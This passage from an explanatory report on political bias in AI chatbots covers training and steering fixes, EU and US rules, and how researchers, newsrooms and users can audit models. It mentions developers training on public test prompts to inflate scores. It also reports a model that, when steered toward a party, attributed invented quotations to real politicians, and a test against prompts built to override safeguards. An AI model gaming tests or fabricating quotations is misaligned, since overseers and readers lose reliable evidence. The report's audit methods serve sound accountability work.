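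A developer can train on a published test's prompts and raise the score without improving anything else. A good arrangement would combine a public set of prompts, which anyone can rerun, with a private set held by an outside auditor. In their system cards, developers should also report the results for each political side, with and without the system prompt, and state whether they kept the test prompts out of training. Anthropic's card covers the system prompt, but its political section covers neither the results for each side nor whether the test prompts were kept out of training.

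### Corrections and what they cost

#### Consistency training

The researchers behind *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (May 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to treat both sides alike. They used about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge model rewarded direct and thoughtful help. For the other half, it compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference text and gave the highest reward for landing midway. The reward for this second half was a product:

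reward = balance × helpfulness

The reward is the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score. A perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question has a helpfulness score of almost zero, so its reward is almost zero too. If the researchers had added the two scores, the same answer could have earned half the maximum reward.

Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%. A second measure, which the researchers call helpfulness consistency, averages the helpfulness of single answers and doesn't compare the two sides. It rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, which shows that the model became more willing to argue a position on request, so in this case it became more balanced without becoming less useful. The evaluation used a different judge, GPT-5.5, from the one used in training, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes it less likely that the model had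 merely learned to score well with one judge.

The main risk is to accuracy. The midpoint between a left-wing text and a right-wing text isn't always true, and a model that learned to aim for it on climate science would become less accurate. The researchers say that their method targets only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone. But their three further tests measured how the model valued different people's lives, how even-handed it was and which policies it preferred, not its factual accuracy.

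Gemini also wrote the reference texts. If its right-wing examples were weaker than its left-wing ones, the model would have learned a lopsided idea of balance. The training covered American and Western topics in single exchanges, so its effect may not last in a long conversation with a user who gradually reveals a political view.

#### Removing a partisan direction inside the model

Tam (June 2026) tried to correct the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it. The model processes text in 32 layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed it 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the writer's party from those numbers.

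By layer 18, the classifier rated a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the writer's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the model holds more information about a writer's politics than its answers reveal.

The classifier defines a direction in the space of those 4,096 numbers, with Republican text further one way and Democratic text further the other. Removing it takes one subtraction:

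h(new) = h − (h · w)w

Here *h* is the list of numbers at layer 18, *w* is the partisan direction scaled to length one, and *h · w* measures how far *h* points along *w*. Adding a multiple of *w* to *h* pushes the text towards one party.

Tam tested both on 150 unfinished sentences. With the direction removed, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with plain facts about the senator from Vermont. But it completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument, "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and it still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, that later layers may rebuild it, or that some of the bias is spread throughout the model.

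A worse side effect of pushing the model towards a party was that it began attributing invented statements to real politicians and experts whose politics fitted the push. At the gentlest setting, it produced a quotation from a Republican congressman on Medicare for All. Even removal produced a fabricated newspaper byline in one case. Small models often invent details anyway, and Tam's table of examples omits the unaltered model, so it doesn't show how much of the fabrication the intervention caused. A developer who tried this would need to check facts as well as slant.

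#### Correcting a draft before the user sees it

In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues had five small open models summarise 100 videos of speeches in Congress from their transcripts. A judge model rated each summary's neutrality from 1 to 5. The average was 4.24 when the request was neutral and 1.72 when it was worded in one side's language. The 1.72 is based on the scores for each model; the abstract gives 2.14.

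The slanted wording also reduced accuracy. Llama 3 8B's score for sticking to the facts in the transcript fell from 4.87 to about 1.9, so correcting a summary's slant may also make it more accurate.

The researchers compared several remedies. Instructing the model to identify the policy, list the arguments on both sides and ignore the user's framing raised the average to 4.16. Preference training raised it to 3.98. They also tested a three-step method against requests designed to override the models' safeguards. The model wrote a draft, criticised the draft's loaded language and partisan framing, then rewrote it using the criticism and the original transcript. Average neutrality rose from 2.47 for the drafts to 4.49 for the final versions. Adding the earlier instruction to the first step raised the final average to 4.56.

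These figures come from one judge model, without human ratings. The method also has the model write three texts for every one the user receives, which makes it slower and more expensive. More seriously, it deliberately removes the slant the user asked for. That suits a summary of a debate, but a campaign worker who asks for a speech against a carbon tax would get a balanced briefing. A developer would have to apply the correction only to tasks that call for neutrality.

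#### Changing the system prompt

Developers can write a new system prompt in minutes, without training the model again. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more users trust models prompted to be more neutral.

The consistency-training team tested Anthropic's public even-handedness instructions on Claude models. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate, so the average of the two hardly changed. Adding caveats can make two answers more alike but less useful.

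A neutral system prompt on the chatbot's website may not affect much of the machine-written text on the web. Anthropic notes that customers who use its developer interface can set up Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy, and companies that produce articles in bulk probably use such an interface.

#### Filtering machine-written text out of the training data

Filtering machine-written pages out of the training data could stop a model from learning the slant of earlier models, but detectors miss many of these pages. Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of 73% for Open Pangram on unfamiliar English texts. If 300 of every 1,000 collected pages are machine-written, a filter with that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1% removes 219 machine-written pages and 7 human-written ones. Of the 774 pages left, 81, or about 10%, are machine-written.

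Under the feedback formula used earlier for successive models, the filter would reduce the final slant from 1.43 to 1.12 times what each model adds. This benefit is modest, and it would be smaller in other languages, where the detector misses more machine-written text. The filter could also introduce bias if it wrongly flagged one political side's writers more often than the other's.

Filtering out machine-written pages doesn't change the slant of human text or affect synthetic data that a developer creates on purpose. Anthropic lists removing duplicates and classifying pages among its data-cleaning methods, but it doesn't say in its description of the training data whether it looks for machine-written pages.

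### Marking and procurement rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as machine-written, with exceptions such as tools that only help with standard editing. It also requires those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

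The act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to meet the marking duty, so anyone checking an older system should check the act's current wording. Neither duty requires text to be politically neutral. The exception for edited text probably covers most newspaper articles, so an auditor can't treat a missing label as proof that a person wrote the article. Reliable marks would help developers filter text, but rewriting a text can remove them.

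The main American rule, the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can comply by disclosing such judgements, for example in a system prompt or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to write these principles into contracts and to collect documents such as model cards and usage policies. The rule therefore relies more on disclosure and intent than on a measured score.

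### Can a government test for neutrality fairly?

Brookings argues that the White House is pressing companies to make their products more conservative under the guise of neutrality. The order's wording supports the objection, since its examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all ideas that conservatives criticise. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid these subjects, or to lean right on them to be safe. Most developers sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on government purchases could change the answers that private users get.

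The two requirements can also conflict. Suppose an agency asks for a summary of research on hiring discrimination, and many of the studies discuss systemic racism. Leaving the idea out would misreport the studies, but an official who reads the order strictly might see a summary that includes it as ideological.

Defenders can reply that a government has to specify what it buys, and that official letters and reports shouldn't favour a party. Without a public rule, company executives decide how a model leans, and voters can't remove them. The order also lets companies sell other models to private customers, and its disclosure option is milder than a ban on particular opinions. These are good reasons for a government to test the models it buys, but they don't justify a list of examples taken from one side. A fairer rule would use mirrored prompts, publish them, have supporters of both parties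 check the scoring, and give the testing to a body that the president can't direct.

So far there is little evidence that this pressure has changed chatbots. In 2025, Brookings compared seven chatbots with earlier results and found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream ones except Grok, whose owner had openly demanded changes. Those tests came too early to show the effect of the December guidance, and political quizzes could miss a company's decision to have its model say less about race or gender. An auditor could check for this by making the same requests about the subjects listed in the order and about comparable right-wing subjects, then comparing refusals and answer lengths before and after a company wins a federal contract.

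## How educators, researchers, newsrooms and users can audit

Teachers, researchers, reporters and ordinary users can do much of the auditing described so far, because anyone with a chatbot account can send requests and compare the answers.

### The case for outside audits

A developer can sincerely aim for neutrality and still fail to achieve it. After OpenAI responded to the reader study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the researchers replied that they had measured how slanted the models look to users, not the companies' motives, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Outsiders also have no product to defend, and they can ask questions that a company might leave out. Westwood's team asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of their suggestions to the study, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

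Outside auditors may also know local politics better than developers do. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test of models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral. The team used statements from the questionnaires that match Danish voters with candidates, and concluded that people should not use chatbots for political advice. A developer that tests mainly in American English would probably not use such statements.

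Outsiders can also test products as ordinary users encounter them. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used bots that clicked, scrolled and typed like a person browsing. The bots worked from five European countries before the 2024 European Parliament election and from 15 American counties before that year's presidential election. They entered neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" into four search engines, ChatGPT and Copilot, and collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

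The researchers counted how often each party or issue came up, then compared the counts with polls, past results and news coverage. In Europe, the search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these measures would predict. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% with the economy excluded. The chatbots were more balanced, though the sample of 205 answers was small for so many places. The counts also don't measure support, since an article warning against a party counts the same as one praising it. Still, an audit of chatbots' opinions alone would have missed the pattern in the search results.

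### What users and students have found

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed a problem while using a product and then investigated it. In one, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping cut out the colleague. Other users then ran their own tests. One posted a long picture with Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the program was responding to McConnell's red tie, but the preview still showed him after the ties were swapped. Twitter had said that it tested the feature for bias before launch. After the users' tests, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

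Users of the travel site Booking.com found that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still got 2.5 out of 10. A researcher's formal audit backed them up, and the site later lowered the minimum to 1. Small businesses accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but nobody ever proved the claim, and other users thought Yelp's filter was removing reviews from accounts that looked fake. The claim was harder to prove than the one about Booking.com, where a guest could enter the lowest marks and see the score, because a restaurant owner couldn't see what would have happened to the same reviews if the restaurant had bought an advertisement.

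Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched news and social media for more, so their collection can't show how often users' suspicions are right. None of the 15 cases tested a chatbot for party bias. Public attention is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. For example, hardly anyone investigated when Twitter's cropping also cut the heads off two women in a picture with two men.

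In *WeAudit*, 45 students in two university classes had a ten-minute introduction and then 40 minutes to test an image generator. They produced 164 reports of possible harm. When 84 online workers checked the reports, an average of 80% said they could understand why the student found the output harmful. This doesn't confirm that the output was biased, since a clear report can still be wrong.

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, worked with 17 teenagers in the week before the 2024 presidential election. The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. They logged 32 inputs that they judged had produced a problem, and the researchers agreed with all 32. With so few entries, the teenagers' true error rate could still be up to about 9%. The perfect score also doesn't account for problems they missed, and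 15 of the 17 already had some computing experience.

Comparison helped in both studies. About 74% of the university students' reports compared the outputs of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with images of "Pakistani people" until they saw that images of "Indian people" were visibly better in quality. Slant in an article is harder to spot than a stereotype in a picture, because a reader can't see what the article leaves out. These results are therefore good evidence that non-experts can find problems worth investigating, but weaker evidence that they can measure political bias without a set procedure.

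### Class audits

A teacher's examples can influence what a class finds. Between the teenagers' two rounds of testing, Solyst and colleagues gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, with examples about race and gender. The share of inputs about social identity rose from 11% to 48%, while the share about controversial topics fell from 29% to 14%. In the university classes, students who viewed more worked examples reported more problems per prompt, but they often submitted slight variations on the examples. If a teacher starts with three examples of left-wing bias, students will probably find more of the same.

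Teachers are safer beginning with one example from each side and assigning the issues by lot. Each student writes a pair of mirrored prompts on an issue, and a classmate checks that they differ only in the political side. Students then score texts that someone else collected. Nobody has to reveal a party preference. The teacher should grade the method, so that a student who finds no bias does as well as one who finds a lot.

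Some people at schools can run more extensive audits. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) lists a California high school as the author's affiliation. The study scored 1,800 responses from six models with zero-shot classification, in which a program sorts texts into categories without having trained on labelled examples of those categories.

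### Repeatable tests by researchers

Researchers can build tests that others can rerun on each new model. Elbouanani and colleagues published a framework that changes only the name in a sentence. To check that their artificial sentences were a fair substitute for real ones, they measured how favourably a model treated each name in both kinds of text. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the language and the collection of real texts. A high correlation means that the artificial sentences rank the names in much the same order as the real ones, but they may still overstate or understate the bias.

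Tracking a model over time requires a fixed set of prompts, but a developer can train on prompts that stay public for years. A researcher could keep half the prompts and replace the other half each round. If scores improve only on the old half, the developer may have trained the model on those prompts.

The scorer also has to stay the same when an audit compares texts over time. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot moved to the left between March and September, but the company behind her judge model updated it in July. The judge may have changed rather than the chatbot. If she saved the March texts, she can have the new judge score both sets. A judge model she can download is safer still, because nobody else can update her copy.

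### The *Washington Post*'s test

Newsrooms can audit chatbots for their readers. In mid-2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or arguments from both sides. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

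| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. That is right for Grok if balance means that left-wing and right-wing answers roughly cancel out. But Grok gave both sides in only 27% of its answers, less often than any other model except DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. Claude gave both sides about twice as often, but all its one-sided answers leaned left. Someone who asks a single question is therefore more likely to get a one-sided answer from Grok, though Claude is more likely to push the public consistently to the left over thousands of questions.

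The percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per model. With that sample size, Claude's 43% share of left-only answers has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it can't be distinguished from Grok's or Arya's. But the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be explained by chance.

In Anthropic's own test, which asked for help with each side in turn, its models scored well above 90% for even-handedness. The *Post* instead asked political questions and looked at which arguments the models gave. Claude's results in the two tests can differ without contradicting each other, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue against it when someone just asks about it.

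The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory. Under the *Post*'s categories, including that argument helps make an answer balanced, but many readers would disagree. The *Post* published its code and supplementary analysis, so critics can reclassify such questions and see whether the ranking changes.

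A newsroom can also work with a specialist organisation. For their test of foreign propaganda, NPR and NewsGuard developed 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR then analysed the answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks, so its reporters didn't have to establish from scratch which claims were false.

Reporters covering an audit should ask for the rate of each kind of failure separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a finding by Forum AI, the organisation behind NewsBench, that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. An accurate, balanced answer with a weak source would also count as a failure, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were biased.

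### Newsroom drafts and records

A newsroom can test drafts for political bias before publication. If a reporter gives a model notes about a Democratic mayor who missed a budget deadline, an editor can change "Democratic" to "Republican" in a copy of the notes, have the model write ten drafts from each version, and compare them. If the Democrat usually "delayed" the budget and the Republican usually "failed" to deliver it, the editor can check the real draft for similarly slanted wording. The same test works for headlines and summaries, where a single word matters more because the text is short.

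To find out where a slant came from, the newsroom also needs records. For each article in which someone used a model, it should keep:

- the tool, model version and date
- the prompt and any notes or documents the model received
- the model's draft and the published text
- the name of the editor who approved it

An auditor can score a random sample of the model's drafts and their published versions for political slant. If the drafts lean and the articles don't, editors are correcting the model. If the articles lean more than the drafts, people added to the slant. Guest writers use models on their own computers, so the newsroom has to ask them for their drafts.

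Few American newspapers seem to have public rules on AI use. Russell and colleagues read 100 articles flagged for AI use, and only seven of the newspapers that published them had a public AI policy, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. Owners could change that faster than individual editors, because one company policy would cover all of a group's titles. Boone News Media had the highest share of any newspaper group, with machine-written text in 20.9% of its articles.

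### Mirrored prompts for ordinary users

In early 2023, a Twitter user claimed that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. According to *The politics of AI*, Brookings researchers confirmed this in mid-April. When they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem too. Without the dates, the two results would seem to contradict each other.

A user who sees a chatbot refuse to write a poem about Trump but write one about Biden should repeat both requests, because one pair is weak evidence. Suppose the chatbot refuses 20% of political poems at random, whoever they are about. It then has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of refusing the Trump poem and writing the Biden one. If 1,000 people try the pair once, about 160 will see apparent bias against Trump and another 160 will see it against Biden. Only one set of screenshots may then spread on social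 media. If a user sends each request five times, the chance of five refusals for Trump and none for Biden is about 1 in 10,000.

Each attempt needs a new conversation, with memory off if the chatbot allows it. A useful report to the developer or a researcher includes the exact prompts, the date, the model's name, the full answers and the number of attempts, counting those that showed no bias. The number of attempts matters most because ten biased answers are alarming if there were only ten attempts but may be chance if there were 500.

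### A small audit from start to finish

The following example uses invented data, but one person could carry out the audit, or a class of 20 could take one issue each. The auditor wants to know whether a chatbot helps the left and the right equally well. She asks a Democrat and a Republican to agree on a long list of contested American issues and picks 20 at random. She publishes her plan, including the prompts and scoring rules, before she sends any requests.

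She uses five templates: a speech, a letter to a newspaper, a blog post, a school essay and a leaflet. She uses each one to request an argument for one side of an issue, then for the other. She sends every request four times, so 20 issues give 20 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 800 texts.

A judge model rates how well each text argues the requested side, from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (a full and specific case), and people from both parties check a sample of the ratings. For each issue, the auditor subtracts the average for the right-wing side from the average for the left-wing side. Four of her 20 results look like this:

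| Issue | Left-wing texts | Right-wing texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 3.2 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Border enforcement | 3.3 | 2.5 | +0.8 |
| School vouchers | 2.9 | 3.2 | −0.3 |

Over all 20 issues, the mean difference is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The margin of error depends on the number of issues:

margin = 2.09 × 0.4 / √20 = 0.19

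The multiplier is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because 20 issues give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.34, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. The auditor could write, "Left-wing requests got slightly better help on average (0.15 points out of 4), but with 20 issues we can't tell whether the chatbot favours either side." It would be wrong to write either "the chatbot leans left" or "we found the chatbot to be neutral".

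With 80 issues and the same mean and standard deviation, the margin falls to 0.09 and the interval is about 0.06 to 0.24. She could then write: "The chatbot gave left-wing requests somewhat better help, by 0.15 points out of 4 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.24)." She also has to discuss the size of the difference. If her plan named 0.2 points as the smallest difference that matters, she has good evidence of a lean but can't say whether it is large enough to matter.

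If she sends each request once, 80 issues produce 800 texts, the same number as 20 issues did. The difference on each issue is less precise, but if texts on the same side of an issue have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.28, which is still narrower than with 20 issues. She would only need to repeat a small sample of requests to see how much the answers vary.

An auditor needs to choose the number of issues before she starts. If she tests 20, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise continues to 80, her chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 9%. If the first 20 were only a trial run, she should say so and draw 80 new issues.

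### Access and training

Users can help audit a model's outputs even if they don't know what happens inside it and have no training in statistics. Inside access matters less for this kind of test because the outputs are what readers get. Students in the classroom studies found problems after a short introduction, though it wouldn't have prepared them to estimate how common those problems were. It makes sense for users to report patterns and for researchers to test them on a larger scale, as happened with Booking.com's ratings.

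Even trained outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate of how often ChatGPT gives biased answers in real conversations unless rules give them access to the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but a chatbot may fall outside those categories. Rules written for chatbots could require developers to allow automated testing for research, announce updates, keep old versions available for a time and let approved researchers study anonymised samples of political conversations. People tell chatbots things they would never post online, so to protect privacy, researchers might have to run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

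### Partisan auditors

An auditor with a political aim can easily find examples to support it. Suppose a chatbot gives left-slanted answers to 10 of 100 prompts, right-slanted answers to another 10 and balanced answers to the rest. Someone who publishes only the left-slanted answers has ten real examples of left-wing bias, even though the chatbot favours neither side overall. Searching selectively needn't be dishonest. One teenager in the study by Solyst and colleagues asked an image generator for "Stolen elections" because she wanted an output she disagreed with, and it produced one.

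MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, cited its own organisation's research to dispute OpenAI's claim to have reduced bias, and wrote that the research showed "just how bad its leftist bias has been". The group's findings may still be correct, and other studies have also found that ChatGPT leans left, but the group's politics make it more important to know which prompts it tried but didn't report.

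Publishing a plan in advance exposes selective reporting, because anyone can compare the planned prompts with the reported ones. But an auditor can still test prompts privately and then publish a plan that includes only the ones that gave the desired result. A politically mixed team helps with this problem. Each side can write half of the prompts and veto unfair wording, and both can score the same texts without knowing which model wrote them. Such a team won't necessarily deadlock. The Polarization Research Lab reports that Democrats and Republicans in the reader study agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

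If the two sides still disagree about some texts, they should publish both sets of scores. A bias that appears in both sets is much harder to dismiss than one that appears only in the scores of the side that opposes it.

### Who does the work

The hardest objection to answer is that public audits shift the burden from companies to the public. The students in the *WeAudit* study tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they filed, and AI developers who reviewed the results worried about this "invisible labor". Some of them said they would prioritize reports that surprised other users, partly because those could attract media attention. A company that does this gets free testing but may fix the most embarrassing problems before the most harmful ones.

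*WeAudit* calls for companies to pay user auditors fairly. Paying per report would reward people for finding faults, including doubtful ones, and ignore the hours in which they found nothing. Paying by the hour avoids this but attracts people who only pretend to test. Money from the company also weakens the independence that justifies an outside audit, so a fund that companies pay into but don't control would be better.

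Public audits are easier to defend if they supplement the developer's duties rather than replace them. Even when users show that a chatbot treats two politicians differently, only the developer can retrain it. The developer should still test every version before release, answer well-documented reports by a fixed date and publish what it changed.
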